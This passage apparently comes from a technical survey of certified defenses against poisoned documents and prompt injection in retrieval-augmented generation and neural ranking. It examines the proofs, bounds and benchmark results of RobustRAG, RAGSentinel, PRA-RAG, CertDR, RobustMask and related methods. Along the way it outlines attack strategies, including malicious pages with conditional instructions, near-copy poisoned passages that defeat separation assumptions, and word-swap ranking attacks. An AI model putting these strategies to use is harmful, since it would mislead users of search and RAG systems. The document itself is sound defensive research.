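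Putting the chosen documents in one prompt creates another weakness. A malicious page could instruct the model to answer "Everest" when the prompt contains only that page and "Fuji" when it contains others too. The page's separate answer would not contradict the others, so the page would be selected and its instruction would take effect in the final prompt. RobustRAG doesn't have this weakness when each passage has its own group, because the model never receives two passages together.

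For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG draws many small samples of documents, answers from each sample, and applies the same selection to the samples. Documents are sampled by weight, and higher-ranked documents have more weight. If malicious documents have 10% of the total weight, a sample of two has an 81% chance of being clean, meaning that it contains no malicious documents, and the chance that at least half of 20 samples are clean is at least 97.9%. The attacker's budget is a share of the weight instead of a number of documents, so the positions of the malicious documents matter. With the weights that Shen and colleagues use for 50 documents, the first document has about 10% of the weight, and the last thirty together have about 12%. An attacker who holds the first four places has 35%, which is too much for the guarantee to hold.

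ReliabilityRAG did better in tests against real attacks, though these results aren't certified. On RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B, it answered 70% of questions correctly without an attack, 68% with a malicious instruction in the first document and 60% with one in the tenth. RobustRAG's keyword version scored 56%, 53% and 55% in the same test. Without a defense, accuracy fell from 64% to 49% when the instruction was in the first document and to 12% when it was in the tenth.

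### When the poison has to look different

Quan and colleagues also filter documents before the language model answers, but they use the internal state of a separate encoder to look for poisoned documents. Their method, RAGSentinel, runs this encoder on the question alone, then on the question with each document, and records how each document shifts the encoder's state. It limits unusually large shifts and subtracts the average shift, which mainly reflects the shared topic. It then estimates the majority's direction with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the shifts. A minority of extreme values can't move this point very far. Documents whose shifts point away from the median or from their nearest neighbors get a high score, and RAGSentinel keeps the half with the lowest scores.

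The theorem guarantees that every document the filter keeps is benign, under three assumptions: fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned, the benign shifts lie close together, and every poisoned shift points in a clearly different direction from every benign one. The gap between the scores of benign and poisoned documents must also be large enough for the filter's cut-off to fall between them. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that false documents may not always meet the third assumption, and they don't report how often the theorem's conditions hold.

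One of the conditions shows how demanding they are. Let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between two benign shifts after subtracting the average, and $\mu_b$ the benign shifts' mean. The theorem requires

$$\lVert\mu_b\rVert>\frac{k}{k-2e}\,\Delta.$$

With ten documents and one poisoned, the right-hand side is $1.25\Delta$. Subtracting the average makes the ten shifts add up to zero, so the mean of the nine benign shifts is one ninth as long as the poisoned shift. The benign shifts must therefore differ from each other by at most about one eleventh of the poisoned shift's length. Nine web pages that answer a question in different words, or don't answer it at all, may well differ by more than that.

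One published case study also lists scores of about 3.9 for two poisoned documents and 2.6 for a benign one, although a document's score can't exceed 2 under the printed formula. The code probably computes the score differently from the method that the theorem covers.

In the experiments, when one of ten documents was poisoned, attacks succeeded on at most 11% of questions across three datasets, three language models and three kinds of attack. With four poisoned documents, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one, even though the six benign documents were still a majority. Four poisoned documents is within the theorem's limit, so the failures must have occurred because its other conditions were not met.

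PRA-RAG needs a similar assumption for its stronger claim, that the chosen group is free of poison. Its bound on the vector requires only a majority of clean groups, but a majority alone doesn't ensure a clean choice. The appendix therefore assumes that most clean groups lie within some ball and that every group with a poisoned passage lies outside it by a margin, although Tan and colleagues write that they don't assume clean and poisoned passages are strictly separable. They state that without this margin, no method based only on the geometry of the groups can guarantee a clean choice.

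This margin is doubtful when the center is itself one of the groups, as in PRA-RAG's algorithm. Suppose any two clean passages have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and a poisoned passage in last place has a similarity of 0 to all of them. If the vectors have equal length, the group 1-2-3 has a similarity of 0.60 to the clean group 4-5-6, but 0.67 to the group of passages 1, 2 and the poison. The poisoned group is closer because it shares two passages with 1-2-3.

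An attacker who copies a good page and changes one fact can exploit the separation assumption in both methods. RobustRAG doesn't need this assumption, because its guarantee covers a set number of injected passages, whether they are near-copies or nonsense. Tan et al. and Quan et al. each compared their defense with the keyword version of RobustRAG, using Mistral-7B and one poisoned passage written to support a false answer. Each cell shows the share of questions that received the correct answer, then the share that received the attacker's answer.

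| Correct / attacker's answer (%) | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues: no defense | 26 / 46 | 33 / 18 | 17 / 48 |
| Tan and colleagues: RobustRAG | 66 / 9 | 66 / 12 | 56 / 24 |
| Tan and colleagues: PRA-RAG | 62 / 1 | 63 / 1 | 37 / 3 |
| Quan and colleagues: no defense | 53 / 40 | 59 / 34 | 38 / 60 |
| Quan and colleagues: RobustRAG | 69 / 11 | 87 / 3 | 57 / 30 |
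| Quan and colleagues: RAGSentinel | 63 / 4 | 77 / 5 | 63 / 9 |

The newer defenses usually return fewer of the attacker's answers, while RobustRAG gives more correct answers in five of the six comparisons. On HotpotQA, PRA-RAG has a low attack success rate but answers only 37% of questions correctly. With Vicuna-7B, however, PRA-RAG was also more accurate than RobustRAG on all three datasets.

### Joining retrieval and answer certificates

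RobustRAG's certificate assumes a limit on the number of malicious passages in the results, which nobody has proved. Xiang and colleagues consider a small number realistic for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top pages, and they call for retrieval defenses that reduce it. A retrieval certificate could prove the limit. If it proves that at most $e$ malicious passages can reach the top $k$, and the answer certificate holds for any $e$ malicious passages, the answer is safe against every attack within the retrieval certificate's budget.

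Certificates for small edits could provide part of this bound. If a query has a sound top-10 certificate, permitted edits to lower-ranked documents do not increase the count. New passages need a separate limit, such as a cap on results per source.

The two parts must then use the same list and the same count. The answer certificate has to apply to the results after the cap. If reranking or the cap can remove an original result, the certificate has to cover replaced passages as well as added ones. If either part relies on random samples, the total probability of error is at most the sum of the two parts' probabilities, so a 1% risk in retrieval and a 2% risk in the answer give a total risk of up to 3%.

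The retrieval bound also determines how strict the answer stage must be. With three malicious passages among ten, RobustRAG's usual keyword threshold of at most 3 certifies nothing, because the attacker can give any word three mentions. Setting $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$ would exclude a word that has only those three mentions whenever at least five of the seven remaining passages yield an answer. The correct answer would then need to appear in at least four of those seven to be guaranteed to pass the threshold.

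## How loose the bounds are on real benchmarks

A retrieval certificate helps the answer stage only if it covers a reasonable share of queries. With BERT on MS MARCO passages, CertDR certified only 9.5% of queries at $K=10$. Some of the rest are open to attack and others may be safe without a proof, but nobody has published how many belong to each group. The formulas show several ways a safe query can fail the test.

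### A ranker built to reach the bound

In CertDR, an edit can raise a document's smoothed score by at most $o_d$, the largest share of an edited document's random copies that the original could not have produced. Wu and colleagues prove that this bound is tight. For every ranker $f$ and document $d$, there is another ranker $f_*$ that gives $d$ the same smoothed score and that an attacker can push exactly to the limit:

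$$\bar f_*(q,d)=\bar f(q,d),\qquad \max_{d'\in S_d}\bar f_*(q,d')=\min\big(\bar f_*(q,d)+o_d,\ 1\big).$$

This $f_*$ is the worst-case scoring function from the proof of the bound, which gives a 1 to every copy that only the edited document can produce. (The printed proof has two versions of it under each other's conditions, a slip that is easy to repair.)

Suppose "cheap" is the only replaceable word in a page, and its perturbation set shares 18 of 20 words with that of "budget". Then $f_*$ gives a perfect score to any copy with one of the two words found only in the "budget" set, whatever the rest of the page contains. A trained ranker is unlikely to behave like this. The bound is tight in the sense that no smaller number would be valid for every ranker with the same average, so the theorem does not establish how close an attacker can bring BERT to it.

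The actual rise depends on two averages. If a particular edit replaces a share $o$ of the copies, then

$$\bar f(q,d')-\bar f(q,d)=o\,(a_{\text{new}}-a_{\text{lost}}),$$

where $a_{\text{new}}$ is the ranker's average score on the copies that the edit adds and $a_{\text{lost}}$ its average on those that disappear. The bound assumes 1 and 0. If BERT's averages were 0.50 and 0.45, an edit with $o=0.10$ would raise the score by 0.005, a twentieth of what the bound allows. The difference could be much larger if one of the new words appears in the query. Anyone with the model could measure these averages for a given edit, but neither the CertDR paper nor the RobustMask paper reports them.

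A better bound needs more information about the ranker than its average score, and with masking the defender can collect some of it. When an attacker alters one word of a 58-word passage and each copy shows six words, 10.3% of the copies can change. Before the attack, the defender can measure the average score of the affected copies for each of the 58 positions. If every average is at least 0.45, the affected copies can gain at most 0.55 on average, so the smoothed score can rise by at most 0.057 instead of 0.103. This would be a sound version of the factor $\beta$ in RobustMask. But the number of averages to measure grows quickly with the number of words the attacker can alter, from 58 for one word to 1,653 for two and 30,856 for three.

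### Longer texts, larger bounds

If each replaceable word has an overlap of 0.99, CertDR's $o_d$ grows from about 0.10 for ten such words to about 0.87 for 200. If every word of an average MS MARCO passage had this overlap, $o_d$ would be 0.44. For an average document of 1,129 words, it would be 0.99999, and the bound would be vacuous.

Many words have an overlap of 1 and add nothing to $o_d$. For the others, the overlap is at most 0.99 when perturbation sets contain 100 words, the default limit in SAFER. Keeping $o_d$ at 0.10 or less therefore allows at most ten words with an overlap below 1, which is about one word in six in an average passage but only one in 113 in an average document.

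The published results fit this pattern only partly. At $K=1$, CertDR certified BM25 for 12.5% of passage queries and 3.0% of document queries. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a short passage gives the attacker fewer words to change. At $K=10$, BERT's share also falls, from 9.5% on passages to 3.0% on documents. But at $K=1$, BERT did slightly better on documents (15.5%) than on passages (14.0%). This may be because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens. If the operator cuts long documents to a fixed number of words before smoothing, the words after the cut can't affect the score and don't belong in the product.

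The attack budget also makes the certificates depend on length more than necessary. They allow the attacker to replace every word that has a synonym, whereas PRADA changed 7.8% of the words in passages (about five words) and 4.0% in documents (about 45 words). At an overlap of 0.99, $o_d$ for edits of this size would be 0.05 for the passage and 0.36 for the document. Certifying these smaller budgets would require no new copies, because $o_d$ depends only on the words and their sets.

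### The allowance for sampling

CertDR estimates the smoothed scores at positions $K$ and $K+1$ from 1,000 random copies each. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to be from the true value when every score lies between 0 and 1. For two scores and 95% confidence overall, the allowance per score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}\approx 0.043\quad\text{for } n=1{,}000.$$

One estimate may be too high and the other too low, so the measured gap can overstate the true gap by twice the error of a single estimate. This comes to 0.086, the error that Wu and colleagues report. The measured gap must therefore exceed $o_{\max}+0.086$, where $o_{\max}$ is the largest $o_d$ below the cut-off. Suppose the tenth document scores 0.62, the eleventh scores 0.45 and $o_{\max}$ is 0.10. The gap of 0.17 would pass with exact averages, which require more than 0.10, but it fails with 1,000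 copies, which require more than 0.186.

The gaps in a list add up to at most 1, so at most 11 of the 99 cut-offs in a list of 100 can pass, even if no document contains a replaceable word. Averaged over all cut-offs, the certified share therefore can't exceed about 11% for any ranker on any collection. A single cut-off could still have a high share if most queries had a wide gap there, but this test always gives low figures across the lower part of the list.

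More copies reduce the allowance, though only with the square root of their number:

| Copies per document | Allowance, two scores | Most cut-offs that can pass | Allowance, 91 scores | Network runs for 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.086 | 11 | 0.123 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.027 | 36 | 0.039 | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.009 | 99 | 0.012 | 10,000,000 |

The empirical Bernstein inequality can give a smaller allowance than Hoeffding's because it uses the measured spread of the copies' scores. Hoeffding's allows for the widest possible spread, in which half the copies score 0 and half score 1. If the copies' scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the empirical Bernstein allowance for two scores is about 0.04 with the same 1,000 copies.

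### One long document can fail the whole list

CertDR's test uses the largest $o_d$ below the cut-off, so a single long or synonym-rich page anywhere in the list can make the test fail, however many copies the operator draws. In the earlier example, this page was the eightieth document. It had a score of 0.02 and an $o_d$ of 0.40, so it could never reach the tenth document's 0.62.

Checking each document against its own bound avoids the problem, but it needs a reliable score for every document below the cut-off. For $K=10$ and 100 candidates, that means 91 scores, counting the tenth document's, and the allowance rises from 0.086 to 0.123 at 1,000 copies. The eleventh document's score could then reach $0.45+0.10+0.123=0.673$, so the query still fails. With 10,000 copies, the limits are 0.59 for the eleventh document and 0.46 for the eightieth, and the query passes.

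The shortcut arguably needs the larger allowance too. It assumes that no document further down the list has a higher true average than the one at $K+1$, but the list is ordered by sampled averages, so this may be false. A 95% guarantee that includes this assumption has to cover errors in all 91 scores. The smoothed ranker must score copies of every candidate to produce its list, so the document-by-document check can reuse those samples.

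### The range between certificate and attack

The true share of robust queries is at least the share that a sound method certifies and at most the share on which the best known attack within the same budget fails. If these two figures are close, the certified share is close to the true share.

For classifiers, even the accuracy without an attack gives a useful upper limit on robust accuracy, because a classifier can't be right under every attack more often than it is right without one. The convolutional network for which Ye and colleagues certified 81.2% of film reviews had an accuracy of 88.1% without an attack, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of about seven points. The range widens to 23 points with perturbation sets of up to 20 words instead of 100, and shrinks to about two with sets of up to 1,000. For RobustRAG's keyword version on RealtimeQA, the range is 33 points,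 with 38% of answers certified and 71% correct without an attack.

Without an attack, the upper limit on top-K robustness is 100%, because no document has entered the top K through an edit and every query counts as robust. Only successful attacks can lower this limit.

On passages at $K=5$, CertDR certified 15.0% of queries, and PRADA succeeded in 57.4% of attempts. The remaining 42.6% isn't an upper limit on the share of robust queries, because the PRADA figure covers only certified queries and counts any rise in rank as a success.

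PRADA's success rate is also measured per document, while a query is robust only if every document below the cut-off stays out of the top K. If an attacker tried nine documents per query, and each had an independent 20% chance of entering the top K, at least one would succeed on 87% of queries. PRADA's original experiments also targeted only documents ranked 11 to 100. If the CertDR experiments did the same, nobody attacked the passages ranked sixth to tenth, which are closest to a top-5 cut-off.

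When Wu and colleagues looked into the dip in BERT's certified share at $K=4$, they found that attacks could easily move the fifth document into the top four. This suggests that some of the missing certificates reflect real vulnerability, but Wu and colleagues don't report how many.

The attack results for RobustMask are closer to what is needed, because an attack there appears to succeed only if the edited document overtakes the one at the cut-off. With 90% of the words hidden, PRADA was the most successful of the four attacks on BERT, with a success rate of 23.8% for the top ten. If the roughly 42 attempts were one per query, at most about 76% of those queries are robust, with a wide margin of error because the sample is so small. The true share could be far lower, since a robust query has to withstand edits to every lower-ranked document and each attempt edited only one. A lower limit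 would have to come from RobustMask's certificates.

### 58% against 9.5%

Liu and colleagues write that RobustMask achieves a top-10 certified robust query percentage (CRQ) of 58%, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. The two figures measure different things:

| | CertDR, 9.5% | RobustMask, 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted replacements | Listed synonyms | Any word |
| Number of words | All that have synonyms | Not stated with the figure |
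| Documents in the test | Scores at $K$ and $K+1$, largest $o_d$ below $K$ | $K$ and $K+1$ only |
| Allowance for sampling | 0.086 | None in the printed algorithm |
| Bound | Proved | Depends on an unsound estimate of $\beta$ |

Since RobustMask finds the largest number of altered words it can certify for each query, its 58% probably includes queries certified against only one altered word. CertDR's 9.5% is for attacks that can replace every word that has a synonym. Neither set of allowed attacks contains the other, because an arbitrary replacement word may not be on the synonym list, and a full synonym rewrite changes far more than one word.

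A fair comparison would use a budget that both methods cover, such as five swaps from a known synonym list. For a 58-word passage with overlaps of 0.99, CertDR's bound on the rise is 0.05. Masking with six visible words gives 0.43, almost nine times as much. With overlaps of 0.90, CertDR's bound is 0.41, nearly the same as masking's. Masking has the looser bound for synonyms with high overlap because it also covers misspellings, query words and anything else an attacker might write.

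How CRQ changes with the masking rate is another reason to doubt the 58%. With 30% of the words hidden, the standard bound for one altered word is about 0.7, which rules out certifying any majority vote and almost any gap between neighbors. A sound CRQ should therefore be close to zero at low masking rates and rise at first as the rate increases, but Liu and colleagues report that it falls. Their other experiments include rates of 20% and 30%, and if the CRQ results do too, the certificates at those rates can hardly come from a sound bound. The shortcut for $\beta$ could produce the reported trend, and so could counting queries certified against zero changes.

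The same introduction describes a fall in PRADA's success rate from 57.4% to 16.7%. The 57.4% is CertDR's result on certified MS MARCO passage queries at $K=5$, where any rise in rank counts as a success. The 16.7% appears in neither of RobustMask's attack tables, which cover TREC Deep Learning 2019 and cut-offs of 10 and 20. PRADA's success rates in those tables range from 21.4% to 38.1% against BERT, depending on the masking rate and cut-off, and from 0% to 21.9% against BGE. A rate of 16.7% would be seven successes in 42 attempts, so it may come from a masking rate that the tables leave out.

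The comparison between RobustMask and CertDR mixes two collections, two definitions of success and two ways of selecting queries. RobustMask's attack tables have no row for CertDR, so they can't show which of the two methods resists PRADA better.

### Would newer smoothing methods help?

Two papers from 2026 try to tighten smoothing's bounds or reduce its computation, though neither deals with ranking. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies a large language model's answers against word changes. A language model first shortens the input to its most important words. The method then makes 1,000 copies, each keeping some of these words and replacing the others with synonyms. It groups the copies by meaning, keeps only the largest group, and takes a majority vote over the model's answers.

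With ChatGPT-3.5, CluCERT's average certified radius was 1.58 words on short film reviews, 3.51 on news articles and 1.16 on school math problems. RanMASK, the masking defense for classifiers, reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 on the same shortened inputs, so each gain is less than one word. CluCERT was also about 6.8 times faster than a method that has a language model fill in the hidden words, but a BERT ranker that reads mask symbols directly doesn't need that step.

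The proof has several gaps. It bounds the change in an answer's vote share by $\gamma\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the usual masking bound and $\gamma$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that measures how well the replacements preserve meaning. The printed algorithm takes $\gamma$ as an input but never computes it. A value below 1 needs a proof that covers every attack, as with $\beta$ in RobustMask.

CluCERT's use of synonyms is also a problem. Ordinary masking works because a hidden word doesn't affect the copy, but CluCERT replaces the word with one that depends on it. If an attacker changes "Paris" to "Berlin", a copy that doesn't keep this word may now contain "Munich" instead of "Lyon". The attack can therefore affect more copies than $\Delta$ counts.

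Keeping only the largest group can also increase an attack's effect. Suppose an edit affects 100 of 1,000 copies, and the filter keeps 400 copies, including all 100 affected ones. The edit can then change a quarter of the votes instead of a tenth. Wang and colleagues prove that filtering increases the radius if it raises the leading answer's share and lowers the others, but their proof doesn't establish whether the masking bound still holds after filtering. The radius also applies to the shortened text, and changing one word in the original could change which words the language model keeps.

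Even a sound version of filtering might not help a ranker much. Filtering helps a classifier by removing copies whose predictions differ from the majority, but a ranker needs a wide gap between two documents' scores. If the tenth and eleventh results are about equally relevant, cleaner copies will still give them similar scores.

Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, reduce the computation needed for sampling by training a second network to predict the smoothed classifier's output, so that one run replaces 10,000. To allow for prediction errors, they compare the predictions with sampled results on a separate set of images and find an offset to subtract from every prediction. The method covers image classifiers with Gaussian noise.

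The method could save a ranker a lot of computation. Savings on about 50,000 to 100,000 new inputs offset the initial computation, most of which goes into sampling 10,000 noisy copies of each training image. If a ranker needed a similar number of query-document pairs, a search engine that reranks 100 candidates per query would reach that number within 500 to 1,000 queries.

However, RRISE's offsets are too large for the narrow gaps between scores in a ranking. Its main results allow a 25% failure rate. At 5%, the offset ranges from 0.07 on FashionMNIST, a set of simple clothing images, to 0.57 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of objects. CertDR's allowance is 0.043 per score with 1,000 copies. A ranking certificate needs two scores, so even the 0.07 offset would reduce the gap by 0.14, compared with 0.086 for CertDR.

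The certified accuracies are also doubtful. Park and colleagues list 33.91% for CIFAR-100 at every failure rate. But with an offset of 0.57, no image can have a corrected probability above 0.43, and a certificate requires more than 0.5, so the certified accuracy at that failure rate should be zero. The listed figure apparently leaves out the offset.

The guarantee also assumes that new inputs resemble those used to find the offset. A ranking certificate concerns the documents at positions $K$ and $K+1$, which are selected by score, so an offset found from randomly chosen documents may be wrong for them. An operator could calibrate on documents from the same positions in past queries, but would have to repeat this as pages and queries change.

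### How to measure the slack

A direct measurement would apply a certificate and an attack to the same smoothed ranker, with the same queries, candidates and budget. MS MARCO passages are practical because they are short. The budget could be one, three or five word swaps from a fixed synonym list, since both CertDR and masking cover such swaps. An attack would succeed if any document from below position $K$ entered the top $K$, for $K=1$, 5 and 10.

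The attacker should have full access to the smoothed ranker and try every document that the certificate can't rule out, starting with those closest to the cut-off. Each apparent success needs a second check on fresh random copies, because a search over thousands of edits will find some that seem to work only by chance. The results would give the shares of queries that are certified, broken and unresolved at each cut-off. With 1,000 queries, a share of 10% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, compared with about four for the 200 queries in the CertDR experiments.

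For a single swap, the experiment could find the true answer by trying every possible edit. If 20 words in a passage have five synonyms each, there are 100 possible edits per passage and 9,000 for the 90 passages below a top-10 cut-off. Testing 1,000 copies of each edit takes nine million runs per query, or fewer if the experiment first discards edits that are clearly too weak. Allowing two swaps adds 4,750 edits per passage, so larger budgets would need a search that may miss the best attack.

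Repeating the certificate with one change at a time would show where the slack comes from. The first run would use the published test, the second would use 100,000 copies, and the third would also add the document-by-document check. If any safe queries still fail in the third run, the cause must be the worst-case ranker or the remaining sampling error. The experiment should also report the actual rise in score divided by $o_d$ or $\Delta$ for the strongest edits found.

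A first test on BM25 would take little compute, because swaps affect its score only through the query words. Usually only a few words in a passage have a synonym whose perturbation set contains a query word, so a program could often calculate the best attack on the smoothed score exactly. This would show how many of the 97.5% of passage queries that CertDR left uncertified for BM25 at $K=10$ are safe.
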